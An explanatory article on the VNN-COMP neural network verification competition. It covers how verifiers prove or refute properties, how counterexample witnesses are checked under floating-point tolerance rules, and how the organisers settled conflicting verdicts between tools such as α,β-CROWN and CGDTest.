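# Incorrect verdicts by neural network verifiers in the VNN-COMP competition

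## What a verifier answers and how the competition runs it

VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, is a yearly contest between programs that try to prove statements about neural networks. Such a program, called a verifier or tool, takes a trained network and a property, for example that no tiny change to a certain photograph can change the label the network gives it. The verifier tries either to prove the property for every input it covers or to refute it by finding one input that breaks it. Ordinary testing can only refute a property, because a property usually covers far more inputs than anyone could try.

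Researchers founded the competition in 2020, when each team still tested its tool on problems it had chosen itself. Some of the tools' answers have been wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools in that year's main track. Some of the competition's networks issue turn advisories to aircraft, where a false proof does more harm than no answer.

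### The question a verifier answers

A verifier treats a network as a function N that takes a list of numbers (the pixels of an image, say) and returns another list (a score for each possible label). A property consists of a pre-condition φ on the inputs and a post-condition ψ on the outputs. It holds if N(x) meets ψ for every x that meets φ. In the photograph example, φ lets each pixel change by at most a small ε, and ψ requires the correct label to keep the highest score.

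The competition's specification files instead describe a counterexample, an x that meets φ while N(x) violates ψ. The organisers borrowed this convention from SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula has a solution (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*). If the description of the counterexample has a solution, it is satisfiable and the verdict is "sat", which means that the property *fails*, not that the network satisfies its requirement.

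A run can end in five ways.

| Outcome | Counterexample | Property | What the tool hands in |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | exists | fails | the verdict and a witness, the concrete input |
| unsat | does not exist | holds | the verdict alone |
| unknown | undecided | undecided | nothing; the tool gave up |
| timeout | undecided | undecided | nothing; the time limit ended the run |
| error | undecided | undecided | nothing; the tool crashed |

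Unknown, timeout and error score zero, while a wrong sat or unsat loses points. The organisers can check a sat verdict by replaying its witness through the network, but a tool that reports unsat submits nothing they can replay. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for unsat verdicts as a longer-term goal.

The terms for the verdicts vary between documents. The reports often use "verified" for unsat and "falsified" for sat, and the 2021 result logs use "holds" for unsat. In one table for 2026, "instances verified" includes both verdicts. The 3,164 listed there for α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, are 1,982 unsat and 1,182 sat.

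### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. The neurons are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂,

and let x range from −1 to 1. The network computes the absolute value of x, so the true maximum of y is 1. A verifier doesn't know that. It sees only the weights.

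Suppose the claim is that y stays below 2.5. A counterexample is then an x between −1 and 1 with y ≥ 2.5. The simplest way to rule one out is to propagate the whole input range through the network at once, which takes only a few additions even though the range contains infinitely many inputs. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is less than 2.5, no counterexample exists and the verdict is unsat.

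For the stricter claim y < 1.5, the same calculation still gives an upper bound of 2, which neither proves nor disproves the property. In fact, y could only reach 2 if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. The interval calculation does not rule this out because it bounds each neuron separately, although both take the same x as input. A tool with no other method would have to return unknown.

One remedy is to split the input range at zero. For x between −1 and 0, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x between 0 and 1, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. Since y stays below 1.5 on both halves, the verdict is unsat.

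A better bound gives the same result without a split. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. Linear bounds like these preserve the neurons' dependence on a shared input, which the intervals lost.

Finally, suppose the claim is y < 0.8. It is false, so no correct bound can prove it. The verdict is sat, and the verifier needs a witness, such as x = 0.9, which lies in the permitted range and gives y = 0.9.

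### Soundness and completeness

A method is *sound* if, when implemented correctly, it never claims a proof of a false property. Interval bounds are sound because the real output always lies inside the computed range, however loose that range is. Sampling is unsound because it can miss the largest output. Sampling the toy network at x = −0.5, 0 and 0.5 gives a largest output of 0.5. A tool that treated this as the maximum would wrongly report unsat for y < 0.8. It would also report unsat for y < 1.5, which is correct but not proved by the samples, so an unsound method can return many correct verdicts in a row.

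SobolBox, a 2026 entrant, works this way. It estimates the range of the outputs by sampling and optimisation and reports unsat when that range excludes a violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". NNV, from Vanderbilt University, proves most of its properties by sound methods but also includes a statistical method for larger networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

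A method is *complete* if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. Interval bounds alone are incomplete, as the claim y < 1.5 showed. Incompleteness does not make a method less trustworthy. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a thesis chapter from Leiden University, notes that incomplete verification algorithms are typically sound. The organisers' 2025 website also distinguishes "exact (sound and complete)" from "over-approximative (sound but incomplete)" analysis.

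Splitting can make a method complete for ReLU networks. Each ReLU neuron either is off or passes its input through unchanged. Once we fix which neurons are off, the network is a linear function, and a linear program (a standard optimisation problem) can find its exact maximum over a box of inputs. With n neurons there are at most 2ⁿ cases, which is four for the toy network and 2³⁰⁰ for the 300-neuron networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance benchmark. Good bounds rule out most cases early, but a tool can still run out of time. On one ACAS Xu instance in 2026, α,β-CROWN took 12.9 seconds to prove the property and nnenum, a tool from Stony Brook University, took 67. Three other tools proved it, and the remaining eight reached no verdict within the 116-second limit.

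Soundness also depends on which function the verifier reasons about. The toy calculation used real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that many solvers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, so their proofs may not hold for the network as it actually runs. Rounding is harmless in the toy example, where the bound is 2 and the threshold is 2.5, but it could change the verdict if the threshold were only slightly above the true maximum.

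### Attack, bound, split

Most tools combine these methods by running the ones that need the least computation first. They begin with an attack, a quick search for a counterexample. A common choice is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation and pulls it back whenever it leaves the permitted range. On the toy network, an attack that starts at x = 0.3 reaches x = 1 and refutes y < 0.8. If it starts at exactly x = 0, it can get stuck, even though a fifth of the input range consists of counterexamples. This happens because software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to move in. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that no counterexample exists, a point Brix and colleagues make when they call such attacks incomplete.

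If the attack finds nothing, the tool computes bounds. If the bounds are too loose, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, drops the cases it has proved, and splits the rest again. Some tools split the input range, as we did above, and others split on whether a neuron is on or off. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks. Agate, an early-stage tool by David Shriver, runs its attack and its branch and bound in parallel instead of one after the other.

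SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline entered by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, gives a rough idea of how much each stage contributes. It runs an attack, then linear bounds, and then stops, while α,β-CROWN adds branch and bound. In the regular track of 2026, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and proved 544 properties, against 1,182 and 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The totals are not directly comparable, since the tables list 17 benchmarks for SuperSimple and 24 for α,β-CROWN. Still, the gap is far wider for proofs than for counterexamples, so most of the added complexity seems to go into proofs. That complexity also leaves more room for mistakes in the verdict that a property holds, which nobody can check by replaying an input.

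### The two files

An *instance* consists of one network, one specification and one time limit. The network comes as a file in ONNX, a widely used format that stores a network's operations and weights as a graph. The specification comes as a text file in VNN-LIB, a language made for this purpose. In version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, and leaving out the line with the version number, the claim y < 1.5 about the toy network looks like this:

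```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 1.5))
```

The three assertions must all be true at once, and the last one describes the violation. The type "real" explicitly allows the tool to reason in real numbers; an author who wants floating-point reasoning writes "float32" or a similar type instead. Version 1.0 has no such declarations and relies on the convention that names beginning with X are inputs and names beginning with Y are outputs. It never had a formal grammar. In 2026 every regular benchmark came in both versions, while four of the six extended ones came only in version 2.0.

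Larger specifications combine such conditions with "and" and "or". For an image classifier with ten labels, a counterexample is an image within the permitted range for which at least one of the nine wrong labels scores higher than the correct one.

The specification file contains neither the network nor its file name. Roy and colleagues describe this separation as deliberate, since it lets a tool work directly on the file that engineers will deploy. The separation also lets one specification apply to many networks. ACAS Xu has 45 networks and ten properties. Four of the properties apply to every network and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 instances.

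### A competition run

A *benchmark* is a set of related instances that the organisers score together. Anyone may propose one, and the proposer sets the time limits. For example, safeNLP, a set of 1,080 sentence-classification problems, allows 20 seconds per instance, while an aerospace benchmark from Collins with six instances allows an average of an hour per instance. The limits within a benchmark should add up to no more than six hours, although two of the 2026 benchmarks went over, at 11.5 and 15 hours. Teams may tune their tools to a benchmark as a whole, but proposers also supply a script that generates instances from a random seed, so that teams cannot tune to the exact instances of the final run.

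The participating teams then vote on the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams choose it, and the extended track if at least one but fewer than half do. The 2026 edition had 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances and 6 extended benchmarks with 245, for a total of 3,618 instances. A tool that used the full time limit on every instance would run for 147.5 hours. Eleven teams entered the thirteen listed tools, with Vanderbilt and Stony Brook entering two each.

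In 2020 the teams ran their tools on their own machines, which had from 4 to 40 processors, so their times weren't comparable. Since 2021 the organisers have run all the tools themselves on rented Amazon cloud machines of about equal cost, and each team picks the type that suits its method. In 2026 teams could choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, or one of two machines with fewer processors and a graphics card. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on the newer of the two graphics machines, and three ran on the processor-only machine.

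According to the VNN-COMP website, tool developers provide three scripts: one to install the tool, one to prepare an instance, and one to run the tool on it. The run script receives the network file, the specification file and the time limit. Teams submit their code through a web interface, and the system starts a cloud machine, installs the tool and runs it on the chosen benchmarks. Teams can use this system for trial runs before the deadline, and since 2026 they can also run a copy of it on their own servers. The organisers measure each tool's startup time on trivial networks and adjust the time limits accordingly. In 2026, startup times ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds.

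Each tool's run produces a csv file of results, and a scoring script then compares the tools instance by instance. In VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results*, the row for one ACAS Xu network and property has thirteen entries, one per tool. Five are times from 6.4 to 64.8 seconds, each followed by "(h)" for "holds". Six are timeouts, and two are blank.

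## Checking a claimed counterexample

A sat verdict comes with a witness, which is usually easy to check by running the network on it and seeing whether the output violates the property. When the output is very close to the limit, the result depends on rounding, which may differ between computers. The organisers have changed how they handle such cases several times, most recently in 2026. Their decision also affects other tools, because an accepted witness counts against every tool that claimed a proof.

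### The 2026 procedure

Ladner and colleagues describe the check the organisers used in 2026. It has four steps.

1. The checker reads the input values from the witness file. If the file also contains output values, the checker ignores them.
2. It compares the inputs with the input conditions in the original specification, with no tolerance.
3. It runs the network on these inputs with ONNX Runtime, a widely used library for executing networks stored in ONNX files. The organisers fixed the version (1.26.0, with version 1.21.0 of the ONNX package, under Python 3.12). The run uses the main processor, never the graphics card, of the machine type that the tool's team had chosen.
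4. It compares the computed outputs with the output conditions and assigns the witness to a class.

The checker compares inputs exactly but allows some tolerance for outputs. The input is a list of numbers supplied by the tool, so checking whether 1.00001 is larger than 1 requires no calculation. The output comes from a long chain of rounded additions and multiplications, so the tool and the checker can get slightly different values without either malfunctioning.

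| Input | Output in the reference run | Class | Points | Refutes another tool's unsat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| within the limits | violates the property exactly | CORRECT | full | yes |
| within the limits | misses a violation by at most 0.0001 | CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE | full | no |
| within the limits | misses by more | incorrect | penalty | no |
| outside the limits | any | incorrect | penalty | no |

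Ladner and colleagues describe the scoring slightly inconsistently. They first reserve "the regular score for a correct sat result" for exact witnesses, but three sentences later they give full points to witnesses within the tolerance. The table follows the later sentence, which is more specific.

The toy network from the previous section computes the absolute value of x for x between −1 and 1. Suppose the claim is y < 0.8. The witness x = 0.9 gives y = 0.9 and is CORRECT. The witness x = 0.79995 is CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE because its output is only 0.00005 short of the limit. The witness x = 0.7 is incorrect. So is x = 1.00001, because its output exceeds 0.8 but its input lies outside the permitted range.

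In the last two cases the verdict was right, since the property is false. But the check tests the witness, so a tool that finds a real violation but records it incorrectly still loses points. Something like this happened to Agate in 2026. Its developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that post-processes counterexamples produced invalid witnesses, which contributed to the tool's last place. He has since fixed the bug.

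Rounding can also push a counterexample outside its input limits. Attacks often move an input to the edge of its permitted range, and many tools compute in 32-bit numbers, which cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly. If the upper limit is 0.1, the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.1000000015, which is slightly too large. Whether a checker accepts this value depends on the precision it uses for the comparison, which Ladner and colleagues do not specify. It is safer for a tool to move the input slightly inside the limit before writing the file, then check the written values again.

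The reference environment also varies slightly between teams. The software versions are the same for everyone, but the processor depends on the machine type each team picked. In 2026 α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with a graphics card and nnenum on one without, so the same input could run on different processors depending on which tool submitted it. This will rarely change a class, but it could for a witness at the very edge.

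### How a tolerance can refute a correct proof

Suppose a network has a single neuron, y = ReLU(x), where x ranges from 0 to 1, and the output is unsafe if y is at least 1.00005. The largest possible output is 1, at x = 1, so no input reaches the unsafe region and the correct verdict is unsat. A verifier can prove this with one interval calculation.

Suppose a checker accepts any witness that misses the output condition by no more than 0.0001. The input x = 1 gives y = 1, which misses by only 0.00005, so the checker accepts it. This in effect lowers the threshold from 1.00005 to 0.99995, and the property is false at the lower threshold. If an accepted witness can refute a proof, a tool that correctly proved the original property loses points because another tool submitted x = 1.

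Under the 2026 rule, x = 1 is CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE. The tool that submitted it gets full points and the tool that proved the property keeps its own, so two contradictory verdicts on the same instance both earn full points. Ladner and colleagues object to the older rules because one tool could prove the original property while another refuted only the relaxed one. Their new rule still allows this, but the wrong verdict can no longer make the tool with the right one lose points.

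A tolerance on the inputs would be worse, because a network can magnify a small error. Let y = 1000 · ReLU(x), again with x between 0 and 1, and suppose outputs of 1000.05 or more are unsafe. The true maximum is 1000, which is below the unsafe range by 0.05, five hundred times the output tolerance. But if a checker allowed an input error of 0.0001, the witness x = 1.0001 would give y = 1000.1 and violate the property even with no output tolerance. Deep networks can be far steeper than this one, so no small input tolerance is safe for all of them. The exact comparison in step 2 prevents this problem.

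The output tolerance has its own weakness because 0.0001 is an absolute number, which is loose for networks with very small outputs and strict for networks with large ones. Suppose y = ReLU(x)/10,000, x is at most 1, and outputs of 0.00015 or more are unsafe. The largest possible output is 0.0001, a third below the threshold, but every x above 0.5 gives an output within the tolerance. For large outputs, 32-bit numbers above 1,024 are at least about 0.00012 apart, so a witness that misses by one rounding step can fail. A tool developer who sees CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE therefore still has to look at the size of the outputs to know whether the miss was close.

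### From a file format to two rankings

In 2021, VNN-COMP's scoring script settled contradictions between tools by majority vote. In 2022, the organisers introduced a standard file format for counterexamples, which made it possible to settle contradictions by evidence. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes the format as similar to VNN-LIB, the language of the specifications. The organisers accepted a claimed violation, reported as sat, if and only if the tool produced a valid counterexample.

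A witness file was supposed to contain the network's output as well as the input. For the toy network, it would assign 0.9 to x and 0.9 to y. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that for some tools and instances the output was missing or differed from what ONNX Runtime computed for the same input. The rules were ambiguous about how to handle these cases, and the organisers decided to discard all submitted outputs and recompute them from the inputs. The reports for 2025 and 2026 repeat this decision almost word for word.

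The decision had large effects. An appendix to the 2023 report gives the ranking that would have resulted if the organisers had penalised every missing or wrong output:

| Tool | Official score (place) | Score with output penalties (place) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 930.9 (1) | 830.9 (1) |
| Marabou | 594.1 (2) | 531.6 (2) |
| PyRAT | 585.5 (3) | 276.6 (5) |
| NeuralSAT | 547.0 (4) | 469.6 (3) |
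| nnenum | 441.9 (5) | 441.9 (4) |
| NNV | 176.4 (6) | 176.4 (6) |
| FastBATLLNN | 100.0 (7) | 100.0 (7) |

PyRAT would have lost more than half of its score and dropped from third place to fifth. Even the winner would have lost 100 points, the most that a single benchmark can contribute.

Discarding the submitted outputs seems right for scoring, because whether the network misbehaves on an input doesn't depend on what else the tool wrote into the file. Penalizing a missing output would have treated a formatting error like a false claim. Comparing the submitted outputs with ONNX Runtime's can still help developers find bugs, however. A difference in the seventh digit is probably due to rounding, but a difference in the first digit probably means that the tool has misread the network, in which case its claimed proofs for that network are also suspect.

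Recomputing the outputs makes the verdict depend on the machine used. The 2025 organisers encountered this problem while preparing their report. In November, four months after the results were presented, Wu (2025) wrote to participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs were valid counterexamples on one machine but caused no violation on another.

A small example shows how this can happen. Computers usually store a network's numbers with 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. The next 32-bit number after 1 is roughly 1.00000012, and the computer rounds any result between the two to the nearer one. Suppose a network adds two constants, each 0.00000005, to an input x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, its largest output is 1.0000001, at x = 1.

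A machine that works from left to right first computes 1 + 0.00000005. This is closer to 1 than to 1.00000012, so the machine stores 1. The second addition also rounds to 1, so the output is 1. A machine that adds the two constants first gets 0.0000001. Adding 1 gives 1.0000001, which is closer to 1.00000012 than to 1, so the machine outputs 1.00000012. If outputs of 1.00000009 or more are unsafe under the specification, the input x = 1 is a counterexample only on the machine that adds the constants first.

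A neuron in a real network may add up thousands of products, and software libraries divide such sums differently between the parts of a processor or graphics card. Two machines that both work correctly can therefore round the same sum differently. Most verifiers search for counterexamples on a graphics card, and one that only just violates the property there may fail when someone replays it elsewhere.

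Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, responded by publishing two complete sets of results. For one set, they accepted a witness only if its replay in the evaluation environment violated the specification with zero tolerance. For the other, they allowed a tolerance of 0.000001 but did not say whether it also applied to the input limits. The official rankings used the zero-tolerance results.

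| Tool | Score, zero tolerance | Score, tolerance 0.000001 | Incorrect, zero tolerance | Incorrect, tolerance 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

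The only change in the ranking was that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place, but the number of incorrect results across all the tools rose from 62 to 495. Wu's message mentions only the swap when describing the effect on the scores, which makes the tolerance sound harmless.

Comparing the remaining tables of the two sets shows the cause. Every tool has the same number of sat verdicts in both. For five of the seven tools, the number of unsat verdicts falls by as much as the number of incorrect results rises: 382 for SobolBox, 19 for NNV, 18 for CORA, 12 for NeuralSAT and 2 for PyRAT. The tolerance was meant to help tools whose witnesses failed on different hardware, but it added no sat verdicts, and its only effect was to reclassify 433 claimed proofs as incorrect. NNV fell behind nnenum because it lost 19 claimed proofs this way, while nnenum's verdicts stayed the same.

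Kaulen and colleagues do not explain why the sat counts stayed the same. Most likely, near misses already counted as sat verdicts under zero tolerance but could not be used to refute other verifiers' results. The 2026 rule states this treatment explicitly.

The tables also don't show how many of the 433 proofs were wrong. SobolBox bases its unsat verdicts on sampling, so some of its 382 proofs may well be mistaken. PyRAT's developers, by contrast, describe its bounds as always sound. A witness that misses by less than a millionth is consistent with either a correct or an incorrect proof, so someone would have to examine each instance to tell which it is.

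The 2026 rule raises the tolerance from 0.000001 to 0.0001, but a counterexample that needs the tolerance can no longer refute a proof. The rules for the years before 2025 are harder to reconstruct. Ladner and colleagues write that previous editions allowed a fixed tolerance, but they don't give its size, and the rules in the 2022 and 2023 reports require a valid counterexample without mentioning a tolerance. If those editions did use one, it may have been wide enough to hide the rounding differences between hardware, which might be why nobody noticed the problem before 2025.

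| Edition | Rule for accepting a witness |
|---|---|
| 2022 | valid counterexample in the new file format; no margin in the printed rules |
| 2023 | the same, with outputs recomputed by ONNX Runtime |
| 2025 | two sets of results: zero tolerance (official places) and 0.000001 |
| 2026 | no tolerance on inputs; outputs exact, or within 0.0001 without power to refute a proof |

### Real numbers against the reference run

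The 2026 rule determines what happens to a witness that misses by a small margin, but it leaves open whether the reference run is the right test. The limits in a specification are exact numbers, and many verifiers prove their results about a network that computes in real numbers, whereas ONNX Runtime rounds. For example, the network with the two small constants has a true maximum of 1.0000001, but the reference run at x = 1 gives either 1 or 1.00000012, depending on the order of the additions.

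| Unsafe if y is at least | True answer in real numbers | Class of x = 1 if the run gives 1 | Class of x = 1 if the run gives 1.00000012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00000009 | sat | CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE | CORRECT |
| 1.00000011 | unsat | CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE | CORRECT |

Both rows have the same classes, although the true answers are opposite. At this scale, the class depends only on how the reference run happens to round.

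In two of the four outcomes, rounding leads to the wrong penalty decision. Suppose the threshold is 1.00000009 and the run gives 1. The witness is a genuine counterexample in real numbers, but it falls in the class that cannot refute a proof, so a tool that wrongly reported unsat is not penalised. Now suppose the threshold is 1.00000011 and the run gives 1.00000012. The property is true in real numbers and a tool has proved it, but the organisers penalise that tool because the witness is rated CORRECT. The 2026 rule prevents a tolerance from turning an unsat instance into a sat one, but rounding in the reference run can still do so.

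Both verdicts in this last case can be defended. In defense of unsat, one can argue that the specification states a mathematical condition, that the tool's proof establishes the condition for every input, and that the supposed violation exists only because one library added three numbers in a particular order and would disappear on another machine. This argument is hard to rebut if the specification declares its variables as "real", as version 2.0 of VNN-LIB allows.

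The team whose tool reported sat can argue that deployed networks, such as those in aircraft or cars, run as programs that round, not in real arithmetic. The organisers named a particular program in advance, and that program produced a forbidden output on a permitted input, which an engineer would want to know about. The argument is stronger if the specification declares its variables as "float32", but it is still incomplete. The declaration fixes the type of number but not the order of the additions, so another 32-bit run could still fail to reproduce the violation.

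I find it hard to call either tool wrong here, but a competition still has to award points. Ladner and colleagues concede most of this. They write that the reference output is itself computed in finite precision and need not match the real arithmetic that many verifiers assume, so the class of a witness extremely close to the boundary may depend on the numerical details of the run. They call the rule a compromise and say that fixing the software, the platform and the tolerance makes the result reproducible but cannot supply "an implementation-independent notion of validity" for such cases.

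A more independent check seems possible, at least for the real-number reading. A witness is a single input, on which a ReLU network only adds, multiplies and compares. The weights in the file are exact fractions, so a program could compute the true output without rounding. For functions such as the sigmoid, it could compute guaranteed lower and upper limits. In the example, this check would place x = 1 on the correct side of both thresholds. The organisers would have to do substantial work to maintain an exact version of every operation that the benchmarks use, and the result would not show whether the deployed program misbehaves. The check could still protect correct proofs from being penalised because of a rounding error.

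Tool developers can avoid most of these disputes without a new rule. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research into counterexamples that hold up across different hardware, and developers can already use a simple version of this idea. After finding the first violation, they can continue the attack until the output is well past the threshold, then replay the witness in the reference version of ONNX Runtime. On the toy network with the claim y < 0.8, this moves the tool from x = 0.8 to somewhere near x = 1, where rounding error doesn't matter. The method fails only if the largest possible violation is tiny. With the two small constants and a threshold of 1.00000009, the best available input exceeds the threshold by only 0.00000001.

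## Deciding which tool is wrong when two disagree

When one tool reports sat and another reports unsat on the same instance, the organisers usually have no answer key. Nobody has solved most of the benchmark problems before, and proposers often choose them for that reason. For oval21, a set of image classifiers in the 2021 edition, a University of Oxford team searched for the largest change to each image at which a standard attack still found no counterexample, and the smallest change at which simple bounds no longer proved the property. The team then set the permitted change two thirds of the way from the smaller value to the larger. Quick methods can't settle such an instance, so its proposers don't know the answer either.

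Brix and colleagues note that the true answer is generally known only when a tool has shown that an instance is sat by giving a valid counterexample. In 2021 the organisers ran a simple attack, but they used its successes to mark instances as easy and cut their reward from 10 points to 1.

### Counting verdicts in 2021

The 2021 rules penalized incorrect results but did not specify how to identify them or require tools to submit a witness. In *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) call the question of how to judge incorrect results unexpected and describe two answers.

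Under majority voting, the organisers assume that the verdict most tools gave is correct and count every tool that gave the opposite verdict as wrong. Under the "odd one out" rule, they count a verdict as wrong only if a single tool gave it and all the others disagree. If at least two tools gave each verdict, or if only two tools finished and they disagree, the organisers leave the instance out of the scoring.

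Here is what the two rules do with some made-up panels. Tools that reached no verdict are left out.

| Verdicts | Majority voting | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 unsat, 1 sat | the sat tool is wrong | the sat tool is wrong |
| 4 unsat, 2 sat | both sat tools are wrong | instance ignored |
| 3 unsat, 3 sat | no majority | instance ignored |
| 1 unsat, 1 sat | no majority | instance ignored |
| 1 unsat, 2 sat | the unsat tool is wrong | the unsat tool is wrong |

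Odd one out is more cautious, as the second row shows. But if the two tools that answered sat are wrong, they avoid a penalty because they made the same mistake, and the four correct tools lose the points they had earned.

Both rules can penalise a lone tool that is right. Take the toy network that computes the absolute value of x, for x between −1 and 1, and the false claim that its output stays below 0.8. If four tools parse the threshold incorrectly and report unsat, while a fifth finds x = 0.9 and reports sat, both rules penalise the fifth. Running the network on 0.9 would settle the matter, but in 2021 the competition did not require the fifth tool to submit that input.

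DNNF, a 2021 entrant from the University of Virginia, only searches for counterexamples and never claims a proof, so its sat verdicts rest on concrete inputs it has found. If three other tools had claimed proofs on the same instance, DNNF's verdict would still have counted as one vote out of four.

Voting works well if tools make their mistakes independently. Suppose three tools are each wrong on 1% of instances, independently of one another. When one disagrees with the other two, it is wrong 99% of the time. Now suppose two of the three share code and always fail together, again on 1% of instances. In every disagreement, the third tool disagrees with the other two, and it is right half the time.

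The tools entered in 2021 were not all independent in this sense. Debona (RWTH Aachen University) is a fork of VeriNet (Imperial College London), so a bug in their shared code could have produced two identical wrong votes. Other tools shared methods. For example, oval computed its bounds with β-CROWN, which α,β-CROWN also uses. Shared methods are less worrying than shared code, because a sound method can only produce a false proof if its implementation has an error.

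### Two third places

The choice between the rules mattered for third place. The Oxford team's oval and ERAN, from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois, were almost tied under one way of subtracting startup time and far apart under the other.

| Startup time subtracted | oval | ERAN |
|---|---|---|
| one value per tool | 582.0 | 581.1 |
| separate values for processor and graphics card | 581.8 | 643.4 |

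According to Bak and colleagues, the way of judging incorrect results could change the order of the two tools only when the organisers subtracted a single startup time for each tool. The two tools were then 0.9 points apart. Using a single startup time was unfair to ERAN, which ran some benchmarks in a mode that took 3.7 seconds to start and the rest in one that took 7.1, and the fastest tools earned bonus points that year.

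A conflict rule can shift a gap that small even between tools that made no mistakes. A benchmark score is a tool's points as a percentage of the best tool's points. On oval21, oval had 164 points and ERAN 86, which gave them scores of 100 and 52.4. If the organisers had ignored one more instance that both had solved for 10 points, the totals would have been 154 and 76, and ERAN's score would have dropped to 49.4 while oval's stayed at 100.

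The organisers awarded two third places. They wrote that the choice of rule generally had only a slight effect on scores, but that both rules were imperfect and "it may be the case that the mismatching tool was in fact correct". Their published category scores use the odd-one-out rule, although Brix and colleagues, writing two years later, mention only a majority vote for that edition. The organisers proposed a standard counterexample format for later editions so that evidence could settle such conflicts.

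### The burden of proof since 2022

For the 2022 edition, Müller and colleagues write that when tools disagree, the organisers deem a claimed violation (a sat verdict) correct "exactly if it produces a valid counter-example". Ladner and colleagues repeat this rule almost word for word for 2026, but add that a witness accepted only within the tolerance can't refute a proof.

The number of tools on each side no longer matters. If five tools report unsat and one reports sat with a valid witness, the five are wrong. If the one has no valid witness, it is wrong and the five keep their points. Each tool that reports sat must supply its own witness, so when two tools report sat and only one supplies a valid witness, the other should lose points along with the unsat tools.

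When two tools disagree, the one that answered sat has to prove its answer, because the organisers can check a counterexample with one run of the network, while the competition has no format for submitting a proof of unsat.

### Instance 20

In the first year of the rule, the organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for a correct verdict and credited CGDTest, which was wrong. The two tools disagreed on instance 20 of a benchmark that Collins Aerospace had proposed. Its 62 instances use networks that estimate, from sensor readings, how much longer an aircraft component will last. CGDTest, a tool from the University of Waterloo and Borealis AI that searches for violations by gradient descent, reported unsat after 4.45 seconds. α,β-CROWN reported sat, but the version its team had entered did not save the counterexample to disk. The other four tools that took part reached no verdict.

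The organisers therefore had a sat claim without evidence. They gave α,β-CROWN the 100-point penalty and let CGDTest's unsat stand. After the scoring, the α,β-CROWN team supplied its counterexample, which proved that CGDTest was wrong. Müller and colleagues list the instance as sat and explain the case in a footnote, but they left both tools' scores unchanged because the evidence arrived after the competition.

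The penalty reduced α,β-CROWN to 612 points on this benchmark, or 84.2% of the 727 that nnenum earned. With a saved witness, it would have avoided the 100-point penalty and earned 10 points for a correct verdict and 2 for the fastest one, giving it 724 points, or 99.6% of nnenum's total. The missing file lowered its overall score by about 15 points, but it still won by 1,274.9 to 1,017.5.

The organisers accepted 43 of CGDTest's verdicts on this benchmark, 42 sat and one unsat. The unsat verdict, on instance 20, was false, and it was the only proof they credited to CGDTest there. A penalty for it would not have changed CGDTest's place, because 15 penalties on other instances had already reduced its total to −984, which counts as zero.

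The 2021 rules would have handled this instance better. Only two tools answered and they disagreed, so the organisers would have ignored it under the odd-one-out rule.

### When the rule fails

The burden of proof is on the tool that reports sat. If a property is true, no valid counterexample exists, so a tool that proves it loses no points, however many other tools disagree. The exceptions are borderline cases in which rounding or a tolerance makes a harmless input look like a violation. A tool that reports sat mainly risks losing points because its witness is missing or faulty. If it can't replay the witness from its own saved file, it should report unknown instead. α,β-CROWN would have avoided losing 100 points on instance 20 if it had done this.

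The rule also leaves a false proof unpenalised if no tool finds a counterexample before the time limit. On instance 41 of the same benchmark, CGDTest again reported unsat. MN-BaB (ETH Zurich) refuted this verdict in 2.05 seconds, nnenum in 3.94 and α,β-CROWN in 10.1, while VeriNet and PeregriNN (University of California) reached no verdict. CGDTest made the same kind of error on instance 20, but the organisers penalised it only where a rival had submitted a valid counterexample.

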